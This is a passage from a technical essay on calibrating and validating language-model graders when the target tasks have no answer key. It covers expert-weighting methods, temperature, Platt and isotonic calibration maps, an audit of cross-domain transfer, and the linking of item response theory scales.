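where N is the number of seed questions, p_k is the stated probability of bin k, and s_k is the share of true values that fell into it. A bin with no true values adds zero to the sum. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the usual reference for comparing four observed shares with four expected ones. C is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the stated shares this badly or worse by chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the name "statistical accuracy", because "calibration" suggests that the analyst adjusts the experts' answers, and the method leaves them as they are.

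An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones:

I = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / r_ik)

Here r_ik is the width of bin k on question i, divided by the full range for that question. The full range is the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, extended by 10% at each end.

The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Each expert's weight is proportional to their C × I, or zero if their C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest C × I on the seed questions.

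Suppose two engineers estimate how many days each of ten past repairs took, and each engineer gives the same three numbers for every repair. The true values all lie between 10 and 110 days, so the full range runs from 0 to 120.

| | Cautious engineer | Confident engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 10, 30, 110 | 20, 30, 40 |
| True values in the four bins | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
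| Calibration score C | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| Information score I | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| C × I | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 87% | 13% |

For the cautious engineer, the quantity compared with χ² is 2 × 10 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) = 2.1. For the confident engineer, whose 90% ranges missed the truth half the time, it is 10.6. The confident engineer's information score is six times as high, but the calibration score is about forty times lower and decides the result, as is typical. Colson and Cooke report that in a panel of five experts with ten seed questions, calibration scores usually vary over four orders of magnitude, while information scores vary much less.

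Both engineers then estimate the length of a repair that nobody has carried out yet. If the cautious one gives a 30% chance of it taking more than 100 days and the confident one gives 5%, the combined forecast is 27%, compared with 17.5% under equal weights.

The method transfers how much to rely on each expert. It doesn't widen the confident engineer's ranges for the new repair, which may be too narrow again. An evaluator could weight several model graders in the same way but would still have to convert their scores into accurate probabilities.

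The formula for C also treats the seed questions as independent. If a wet winter delayed all ten repairs, the score counts the confident engineer's one mistake several times. Calleo corrects for this by replacing N with a smaller effective number of questions. If the ten repairs carry only as much information as five independent ones, the calibration scores become 0.79 and 0.15, and the confident engineer's weight rises from 13% to 54%. In Calleo's simulations, 100 strongly related questions carried about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the uncorrected score rejected 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5%. Anchor tasks generated from a common template have the same weakness, so a hundred variants of one mathematics problem may give little more information about a grader than a dozen unrelated problems.

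### Whether seed performance carries over

Experts differ enough for weighting to matter. Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of 530 experts in studies since 2006 would fail a test of their calibration at the 5% level. Colson and Cooke examined 33 of these studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. But they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to such comparisons, and adds that they measure performance by C × I, which is also the weighting formula.

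In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) had already tested the method on questions that did not set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time.

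In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to weight the experts and the other half to test those weights. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He also argued that Clemen's procedure is biased because removing a question favours the experts who answered it badly.

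Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, both have predicted equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail is only 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the weights reverse, and the forecast for the missing head is also 0.32. Over all ten tosses, the combined forecasts have a likelihood of 0.32¹⁰, about 1% of the 0.5¹⁰ that equal weights achieve.

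Some of that loss is real, because nine tosses produced bad weights. On ten new tosses with five heads and five tails, the lopsided weights would give a likelihood of (0.68 × 0.32)⁵, half what equal weights would give. Weights based on few questions therefore do have a weakness, but Clemen's procedure exaggerates it.

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on every question. Scoring each answer separately can give them that reason, but Cooke considers this a different goal from finding statistically accurate experts. He compares two forecasters who each use the same ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, equally often. It rains as often as the first forecaster states, while for the second it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The quadratic score, a standard score for individual forecasts,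 is higher for the second forecaster (0.835 to 0.665), although the stated probabilities are badly wrong. An evaluator who needs only a ranking would also prefer the second forecaster, so evaluators should choose a score based on what they want to claim about the target tasks.

For their main test, Colson and Cooke set weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study, scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, and averaged the scores over every possible split. Performance weights had the higher average C × I in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would have a probability of 0.001 if there were no difference. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies and found the same result in 42.

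The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Colson and Cooke had found the performance-weighted forecasts about twice as informative, which roughly means that their 90% ranges were half as wide. These results favour performance weights for someone who would accept slightly worse calibration to get narrower ranges, but they don't show that the weights make the stated probabilities more accurate.

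In an earlier analysis, which Colson and Cooke describe, Eggstaff and colleagues scored forecasts with a measure that was not used to set the weights. The median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions come from overlapping splits of 62 studies, so they provide much less independent evidence than 75 million separate predictions would.

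Results also vary between studies. In the San Diego study, performance weights achieved less than half the C × I of equal weights. Success on held-out questions had almost no correlation with the number of seed questions (0.01), but it did correlate with the best expert's calibration score (0.50). Weighting is of little use unless the panel includes a good expert for it to find.

Cooke and colleagues then tested whether the differences between experts could be due to luck. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the members of a panel to create artificial experts. They repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Experts who do well on some seed questions therefore tend to do well on others.

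All these tests check whether results on some seed questions carry over to other seed questions. The target questions, as Colson and Cooke point out, are rarely resolved, which is why they need expert judgement. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions if experts' scores depend on something specific to the seed questions. The shuffling test can't rule this out. An expert who had recently worked with the data behind the seed questions would do well on all of them, but perhaps no better than anyone else on the target questions.

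### Easier anchors and harder targets

A task usually has a known answer because somebody could solve it, so anchor tasks tend to be easier than the targets. Nie and colleagues tried to limit the difference by selecting 30 answered questions that otherwise met the same criteria as their 500 unsolved ones. Ordinary questions from the same websites would have been much easier. Before the model-based screening, another model estimated an average 51% chance that GPT-4o had answered an unanswered question correctly. For the questions that passed, the average estimate was 14%. These are a model's estimates, and the screening selected for low values, but the drop suggests how much difficulty can vary within one source.

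The label-shift correction fails if mistakes on harder tasks are harder to notice. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation test whether what a model learns from easy tasks still works on hard ones.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, with questions ranging from third-grade science to university level. Encouragingly, models trained on easy questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard questions. But the paper measured how well models answer questions, and a model can get better at answering without getting better at grading.

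In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues tested grading directly by training a scoring model on mathematics problems from the three easier levels of a five-level collection, then using it to score solutions to problems from the two harder levels. A 34-billion-parameter system that used these scores to choose among 1,024 attempts per problem solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set. Choosing a good attempt requires only that better solutions tend to get higher scores, so the result supports the weakest of the four claims, that the scores can rank answers. It doesn't show that a score of 0.8 means the same on hard problems as on easy ones. The harder problems also had answer keys, and because they came from the same collection, their subject and format were nearly the same.

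In 2025, Zhou and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, using their demand ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. These predictions were better than those from models that used the question text directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used to fit the predictor. An evaluator could use such ratings to find target questions whose demands exceed those of any anchor. However, the ratings predict whether a system will succeed, and a grader's errors may follow a different pattern.

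Nie and colleagues tested graders on hard questions and found that as models become more capable, their accuracy rises faster in checking answers than in producing them. They also report that the graders' performance carried over to the 30 answered questions. But accuracy alone is a poor measure of a grader when most answers are wrong, as they were on the examination. An evaluator should also report, at each level of difficulty, how often the grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. If it accepts 5% of incorrect answers on the easiest anchors and 25% on the hardest, the overall average probably understates how often it will accept incorrect answers on even harder targets.

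### Many remote anchors or few close ones

There are few close anchors, though often many remote ones. In expert elicitation, the experts' time also limits how many seed questions can be asked. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that more seed questions give better estimates of an expert's calibration and informativeness but take longer to answer.

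The trade-off can be put in numbers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a grader's verdicts on the target tasks are right, and the true share is p. Let n be the number of independent anchor answers and b the difference between the grader's true accuracy on the anchors and on the targets. The expected squared error of the estimate is approximately

b² + p(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.8, thirty anchors that match the targets perfectly (b = 0) give an expected squared error of 0.0053, or a typical error of about 7 percentage points. Five hundred remote anchors have a sampling error of less than 2 points, but b adds to their total error. They are the better choice only if the grader's accuracy on them is within about 7 points of its accuracy on the targets.

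The evaluator can estimate b only roughly from thirty close anchors. The difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a real difference of less than about 15 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Detecting a 7-point difference with 80% power would take a little over 500 close anchors to compare with 500 remote ones. An evaluator with that many close anchors could estimate the grader's accuracy from them alone, with a typical error of less than 2 points.

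## Fit a calibration map and apply it to new tasks

After choosing the anchor tasks, the evaluator runs the grader on the anchor answers and records each score with the correct label. The evaluator uses these pairs to fit a calibration map, which turns a raw score into a probability that the answer is correct. The evaluator then freezes the map, runs the same grader on the target answers, and applies the map to each score.

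The evaluator has to keep the grader's model and prompt fixed as well, because changing either can change the scores given to the same answers. When Afrin and Shihab reworded a grading prompt without changing its meaning, the share of replies with no usable number ranged from 1.8% to 10.7% across the wordings. The prompt should also leave out anything that won't exist on the target tasks, such as a reference answer.

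### Temperature, Platt and isotonic maps

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The two maps are

temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T), with T > 0

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b), with a ≥ 0

A temperature T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, which corrects an overconfident grader, and a T below 1 pushes probabilities away from 0.5. Platt scaling makes the same adjustments with its parameter a, and its second parameter b raises or lowers all the probabilities together.

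A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the log-odds to 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75. A Platt map with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 also halves them but then subtracts 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.65.

To fit either map, the evaluator picks the parameters with the lowest average log loss on the anchor answers. Log loss is −ln g(S) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − g(S)) for an incorrect one. For an incorrect answer, the loss is 4.6 if the map gave it a 0.99 probability of being correct, and 0.7 if the map gave it 0.5.

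The parameter b also absorbs the base rate of the anchor tasks. When the base rate falls from 60% to 10%, as in the earlier example, the map should multiply the odds by 0.074, which means lowering b by 2.6. A score of 0.9 should then become 0.12 on the target tasks, but the frozen map still gives 0.65. Temperature scaling has no such parameter, and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any T. It therefore neither carries over the anchors' base rate nor adjusts to that of the target tasks.

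Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a correct answer never falls as the score rises. Suppose five anchor answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and only those scored 0.2 and 0.6 are incorrect. The answer at 0.4 is correct but the higher-scoring one at 0.6 is not, so the method merges the two and gives both the average of their labels, 0.5. The resulting map converts a score of 0.2 to a probability of 0, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, and scores of 0.8 and 0.9 to 1. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but with few labels it easily produces probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only one or two answers. It also creates ties, so unlike the other two maps it can change the AUROC.

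### The Brier score

To see whether a map helped, an evaluator needs a measure of how good the probabilities are. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier = E[(g(S) − Y)²]

A lower Brier score is better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is incorrect. Giving every answer 0.5 always yields a Brier score of 0.25, so a grader that scores above 0.25 is doing worse than if it had given every answer 0.5.

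The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. In the first section's example, grader A ranked the answers perfectly but gave 0.8 to all six incorrect ones, for a Brier score of 0.39. Grader B gave every answer 0.4, the true share correct, for a Brier score of 0.24. Changing grader A's higher score to 1 and its lower score to 0 would bring its Brier score to 0. Grader B could not reach 0 this way because it gives correct and incorrect answers the same score.

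### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab tested how well calibration maps fitted on one kind of task work on another. They used eight task domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarization, programming, and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each domain had 40 questions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered them all, and thirteen graders scored each answer's correctness between 0 and 1.

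A transfer uses one grader, fits the map in one domain and tests it in another. Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, so eight open graders with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters give 448 transfers, four graders with 7 to 9 billion give 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 56. Afrin and Shihab then had a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the same questions and ran the first eight graders on its answers, which added another 448 transfers.

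They split each domain's 40 questions once, into 24 and 16, so that no test label helped to fit a map or to predict how well it would do. In each transfer, they fitted the map on the anchor domain's 24 questions and tested it on the target domain's 24. The target's other 16 questions were available as a small labelled sample. But the same questions appear in many transfers, so the 1,176 results contain far less information than 1,176 independent experiments would.

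The table covers the 448 transfers that use the first eight graders and the first model's answers. The last column is the share of transfers in which the map gave a worse Brier score on the target than the raw scores did.

| Map | Labels used to fit it | Average Brier score | Change from raw | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | none | 0.414 | | |
| Platt | 24 from one other domain | 0.362 | −0.052 | 34% |
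| Isotonic | 24 from one other domain | 0.336 | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 24 from one other domain | 0.267 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, pooled | 168 from the seven other domains | 0.251 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 from the target | 0.278 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the target | 0.243 | −0.171 | 9% |

Fitting on 16 labels from the target domain did slightly better than fitting on 168 from elsewhere. The 95% intervals for the last column are wide, at 18% to 48% for the transferred Platt map, 3% to 37% for pooled temperature scaling and 0% to 24% for temperature scaling on the target. These results don't show whether pooling does more harm than fitting on one domain. Temperature scaling's advantage over Platt scaling is more consistent. It held in all ten random splits of the questions that Afrin and Shihab tried, and again on the second model's answers, where the transferred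 Platt map made 24% of transfers worse, pooled temperature scaling 9% and temperature scaling on the target 5%.

Platt scaling probably did badly because it carries over the anchor domain's base rate. In about a fifth of the fits on anchor domains, the slope a fell to nearly zero. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to domains where almost all or almost none of the answers were correct. A map with a slope near zero gives every target answer roughly the anchor domain's base rate, whatever the answer's score.

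The success of temperature scaling is more modest than the table suggests. Giving every answer 0.5 would have produced a Brier score of 0.25. The pooled map only matched that, and the map fitted to target labels barely beat it. The raw scores were much worse because the graders were often confident and wrong. Pulling the scores towards the middle reduced the average log loss by 3.9, so the original loss was at least that high, which is possible only if many incorrect answers had scores very near 1 or correct ones had scores very near 0. Most of the gain seems to have come from removing this unjustified confidence. The graders were also poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.61 on the target questions, not far above the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

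A better Brier score also didn't lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab decided in advance to accept an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise to abstain for a fixed penalty. Platt maps fitted on pooled data from the other domains pushed so many scores below 0.5 that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would have left these decisions unchanged, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

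### Why reweighting did nothing

Afrin and Shihab also tried to correct the Platt maps by importance weighting, which makes the anchor tasks stand in for the target tasks if the two overlap. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the two domains apart from the words of the questions. If c(x) is the probability that question x comes from the target domain and ρ is the share of target questions in the classifier's training data, the weight is

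w(x) = [(1 − ρ) / ρ] × [c(x) / (1 − c(x))]

An anchor question that resembles the target questions gets a high weight. But the classifier nearly always separated the two domains perfectly (median AUROC 1.0), so no anchor question resembled the target questions. The weights were therefore all similarly low, and all were close to 1 after Afrin and Shihab rescaled them to average 1. The weighted Platt map had the same average Brier score as the ordinary one, 0.362.

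None of the anchor questions was relevant, so their weights were nearly equal. This gave an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, which would normally be a good sign but was not one here.

The method worked on an artificial population built from the graders' real scores, where the two sets overlapped and weighting was necessary. The estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as the score with the true weights (0.257). So the failure on the real domains came from the lack of overlap, at least when the questions are described by their words. The sets might overlap more if the questions were described by difficulty or type of error, but Afrin and Shihab did not test this.

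They also tried a label-shift correction, which estimates the target base rate from unlabelled target scores and adjusts the Platt map to it. It helped in an artificial population where only the base rate had changed. Moving between real domains, such as from mathematics to summaries, changes more than the base rate. On those domains, the correction was the only method that made the average Brier score worse than that of the raw scores, by 0.023, and it did harm in 49% of transfers.

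### Why a difference in accuracy is a weak warning

An evaluator might hope to detect a bad transfer by comparing the share of correct answers in the two domains. If 80% of anchor answers and 50% of target answers are correct, the map looks doubtful. Afrin and Shihab show what this accuracy gap does imply. Writing μ for the average probability that the map gives in each set,

CE_T ≥ |π_T − π_A| − |μ_T − μ_A| − |π_A − μ_A|

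Suppose the share of correct answers is 0.8 on the anchors and 0.5 on the target, and the map's average probability on the anchors is also 0.8. If its average on the target is 0.8 too, the calibration error there is at least 0.3. But if the grader gives the worse target answers lower scores and the average falls to 0.5, the 0.3 gap in accuracy doesn't imply any calibration error on the target.

In the audit, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second model's answers it was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab used separate labels to measure the gap and the result. Using the same labels for both would have inflated the correlation to 0.44.

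Measuring the gap requires target labels, which have better uses. The Brier score of the raw scores on the 16 labelled target answers predicted the map's later performance for both models' answers, which the gap did not. Afrin and Shihab also turned the inequality into a formal test that rejects a map when the labels show that its target calibration error must exceed a chosen tolerance. The test rejected no maps in 2,688 checks on the real data. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each domain, it rejected only 13% of the maps whose error was above 0.10. An evaluator with 16 target labels should therefore use them to fit a temperature rather than to test a transferred map.

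### Conditions that a real target would not offer

The audit was possible because a program could assign the labels for every target. In six domains these labels are fairly dependable because they come from checks such as whether the final number matches or a program passes its tests. For summaries and the questions about common falsehoods, the label depended on how many words the answer shared with a reference text, and a small language model decided the borderline cases, including 65% of the summaries. When Afrin and Shihab applied the word-overlap rule alone, it agreed with only a third of the summary labels, so "correct" hardly has a settled meaning for summaries.

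The graders also saw the reference answer and had to judge whether each response matched it, which is easier than judging a response to a question nobody has solved. The results therefore cover a change of subject and format, but don't show what happens when there is also no reference answer.

Both models that wrote the answers were very small, as were most of the graders. The few stronger graders gave different results. For the four graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.299, and a Platt map from another domain made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the raw average was 0.232, and a Platt map from another domain raised it by 0.052. A Platt map fitted on sixteen target labels lowered it by the same amount and made none of the 56 transfers worse. When a grader is better, a map from another domain has less error to correct and is more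 likely to add error. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model in the audit, and it dates from September 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current frontier models.

### Transfers that partly worked

In other experiments from 2026, calibration maps transferred rather well to new tasks. These experiments studied a model's confidence in its own answers rather than a grader's judgment of another model's work, and mostly transferred maps between more similar tasks.

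*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) fitted a Platt map on one question-answering dataset and applied it unchanged to two others. The datasets were MMLU (multiple-choice questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA, which is also one of the audit's domains. Calibration error, averaged over five open models, fell for every pair of datasets. Its best confidence measure came from asking a model the same question 20 times and taking the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning.

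How well this measure transferred depended on how overconfident the model was on each dataset. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.33 on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, but by only 0.18 on MMLU.

| Map fitted on | Fall in calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 itself | 59% |
| TruthfulQA | 57% |
| MMLU | 31% |

A map that lowers confidence works on any dataset that needs about the same reduction. If a model were underconfident on the target dataset, the map would make its calibration worse, and Yeh and colleagues state that transfer requires the model's confidence to be off in the same direction on both datasets. Their percentages also depend on steps other than the map. A language model reworded each answer to express the corrected confidence, and other models judged how confident the new wording sounded. The model that did the rewording also graded which answers were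 correct.

They also compared the maps with one another, apparently within datasets rather than between them. Platt scaling generally performed best and temperature scaling worst, the opposite of the audit's result. This makes sense if b learns the base rate, as the formula suggests, because that helps when the new answers come from the same dataset and hurts when they don't.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, used a small neural network to map a single score to a probability. They tested it with ten uncertainty measures on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about obscure people and things). The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points for one model, Ministral-3-8B, averaged over the ten measures.

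| Map fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 27.1 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| TriviaQA | 9.6 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| SciQ | 12.6 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| PopQA | 20.6 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

Every calibration map fitted on one dataset and applied to another beat the raw scores, by 13.9 points on average, but none did as well as a map fitted on the target dataset. Transfer between TriviaQA and SciQ worked best. Srey and colleagues attribute the weaker results with PopQA to its obscure subjects.

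They also fitted the network on only sixteen labels from the dataset where they tested it. The error was then about 14.6 points on TriviaQA and 13.8 on SciQ, slightly worse than with the map fitted on the other dataset. So a large set of labels from a similar task can work about as well as sixteen from the target task. The comparison would probably favour the target labels more with temperature scaling, because it fits only one parameter and the network fits many.

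A network can also give lower probabilities to higher scores, which helps if a measure ranks answers the wrong way round. With Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, for example, the network raised the AUROC of one measure from 0.18 to 0.82 by reversing its ranking. But a reversal learned on one dataset can be wrong on another. The map that Srey and colleagues moved from SciQ to PopQA cut the calibration error by nearly 19 points but lowered the AUROC by 6 points. Temperature scaling could not have damaged the ranking.

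Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested a larger change of task, from mathematics to factual questions. Their predictor is a small network that takes as input the model's hidden states (the internal values it computes while writing an answer) rather than a score. They trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems with checked answers. Of the two versions they report, one had an expected calibration error of 0.103 on five mathematics benchmarks and 0.104 on five sets of factual questions, although the share of correct answers fell from 64% to 31%. The other version's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

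This is the opposite of a pure change in base rate, which preserves the ranking but miscalibrates the probabilities. The hidden states may contain signs that a question is unfamiliar, which would let the predictor lower its confidence without any target labels. A map on a single score lacks that information, so it converts 0.9 to the same probability on every task. The average also hides differences between question sets. The first version's error was 0.03 on one set of factual questions and 0.14 on another, where the model was right 57% of the time but the average confidence was 0.44.

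The range of answers used to train the predictor may matter too. Ni and colleagues collected answers throughout the model's training, including the early stages when it made more mistakes. When they trained the same kind of predictor only on answers from the finished model, its calibration error on factual questions was 0.176. This approach requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell the use of their models rarely give.

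A decision rule set on one task can exceed its error limit on a similar task. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an imperfect checker to decide which updates to apply while training a model, and wanted at most 8% of the applied updates to push the model in the wrong direction. The share was 7.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they applied the same rule to SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the share rose to 10.7%. Setting the rule again on SVAMP lowered it to 7.4%. They give no margin of error for this comparison.

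These findings conflict with the audit less than they seem to. In the audit, a transferred Platt map also improved the average, by 0.052, but made a third of the transfers worse. Yeh et al. and Srey et al. mainly report averages over models or measures of uncertainty, which can hide such failures. Transfer was also easier in their studies, because the models were overconfident on all the datasets, or the raw scores were so far off that almost any correction towards the true share would help. The audit included domains with very different base rates and answer formats, and fitted each map on at most 24 labels from any one domain.

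Every target task in these experiments had a standard of correctness. Srey and colleagues advise against using their map for open-ended work, because it could assign a high probability to an answer that is biased or a matter of opinion.

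## Link scales through shared tasks, shared models or comparisons

A calibration map works for one grader and one kind of score. When scores come from different tests or graders, the evaluator must first put them on a common scale, which psychometricians call linking. Linking requires the scores to have something in common, such as questions, test-takers, reference cases or opponents.

### The two-parameter model

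Educational testers link tests with item response theory, which gives the chance that a test-taker answers a particular question correctly. In the two-parameter model this chance is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Psychometricians call this slope the question's discrimination, but it describes a question, not a grader's scores.

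A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. On a question with difficulty b = 1 and slope a = 1.5, a system with ability 0 has an 18% chance and one with ability 2 has an 82% chance. With a slope of 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 62%, so a correct answer would be weaker evidence of ability.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of this formula to the answers of more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. Their version adds a third parameter for lucky guesses and is identical to the one above when that parameter is 0. Two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, because the estimate depends on which questions they answered correctly. Ranking the models by estimated ability instead of by share of correct answers moved 23% to 31% of them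 by more than ten places.

The formula fixes neither the zero nor the unit of the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Testers usually set the zero and the unit by giving the abilities of the group that took the test a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 then means "average for this group", which is a higher level on a test taken by strong systems than on one taken by weak systems.

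### Linking through common questions

Suppose weak systems took test 1, stronger systems took test 2, and four questions appeared on both. The shared questions look easier on test 2 because its scale has a higher zero point.

| Shared question | Difficulty on test 1 | Difficulty on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.8 |
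| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The mean-sigma method looks for a stretch k and a shift m that give the shared questions the same mean and standard deviation on both scales:

k = 1.12 / 0.89 = 1.25

m = 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.8) = 1.5

Multiplying an ability or difficulty from test 2 by 1.25 and adding 1.5 puts it on the scale of test 1, and slopes are divided by 1.25. A system with an ability of 0.5 on test 2 has an ability of 2.125 on the scale of test 1. A question that appeared only on test 2, with difficulty b = 1 and slope a = 1.5, gets b = 2.75 and a = 1.2. The system's chance of answering that question correctly is 32% before and after the conversion, since the link only relabels the scale.

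The result depends on the shared questions being equally hard for both groups. Suppose question 4 had leaked into the training data of the systems that took test 2, lowering its estimated difficulty on that test from 0.4 to −1.2. Then k would be 1.98 and m would be 2.87, and the same system would get an ability of 3.86 instead of 2.125. Testers therefore check for differential item functioning, where a question is easier for one group than for another at the same ability, and drop such questions from the link.

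### Linking through common models

Tests can also share test-takers. Suppose ten models took two tests with no question in common. Their abilities have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on test 1, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on test 2. Matching the means and standard deviations gives k = 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 and m = 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.15.

Li and colleagues linked their scales through shared models. Fitting the formula to a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computing, so they split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had 5,600 questions in 50 subsets. They fitted each subset separately and used the models, all of which had answered every question, to put the subsets on one scale. Li and colleagues point out that people can rarely answer every question in this way, because they get tired and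 improve with practice.

Linking two tests through common models always produces a conversion between their scales, even if one measures arithmetic and the other poetry, because any two lists of abilities have means and standard deviations. Subsets of one benchmark plausibly measure the same ability, but an examination and a set of research problems may not. The evaluator should at least check that the models rank in a similar order on both tests. If they don't, the linked ability from one test won't predict success on the other.

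### When the target answers have no key

Both kinds of link need every response marked right or wrong. Target tasks have no answer key, so a grader has to mark the responses, and its errors become part of the scale.

The earlier grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If a system solves a question 5% of the time, the grader accepts 0.9 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23.5% of its answers. If the system's ability is 0 and the question's slope is 1, the question's true difficulty is 2.9, but the difficulty estimated from the grader's marks would be 1.2, so a very hard question would look only moderately hard.

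If the evaluator knew these error rates and they were the same for every system, the formula could allow for them, much as the third parameter allows for guessing. It is harder to correct for a grader whose error rates differ between systems. Suppose the grader accepts 40% of incorrect answers from a system that writes at length. Two systems that each solve the question 5% of the time would then have 23.5% and 42.5% of their answers accepted, and the system that writes at length would seem nearly 0.9 units more able.

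The formula may still fit these marks well, because a grader's consistent preference for long answers produces data as regular as an answer key does. Using the same models on both sets of questions doesn't help either, because the link would match their ability to solve the anchor questions with their ability to satisfy the grader on the target questions.

### Anchoring vignettes

Two graders can be linked through fixed cases that both score. Survey researchers developed a method like this because people use the same answer categories differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) compared how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not.

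Respondents also rated anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people with different levels of political influence. Everyone rated the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings show how each person uses the scale. Relative to their vignette ratings, the Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than the Mexican respondents did, which reverses the original result. The simplest form of the correction replaces each person's self-rating with its position among that person's vignette ratings.

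The correction makes two assumptions. **Response consistency** means people use the answer categories the same way when rating the vignettes as when rating themselves. **Vignette equivalence** means everyone understands a given vignette as describing the same level of influence, apart from random error.

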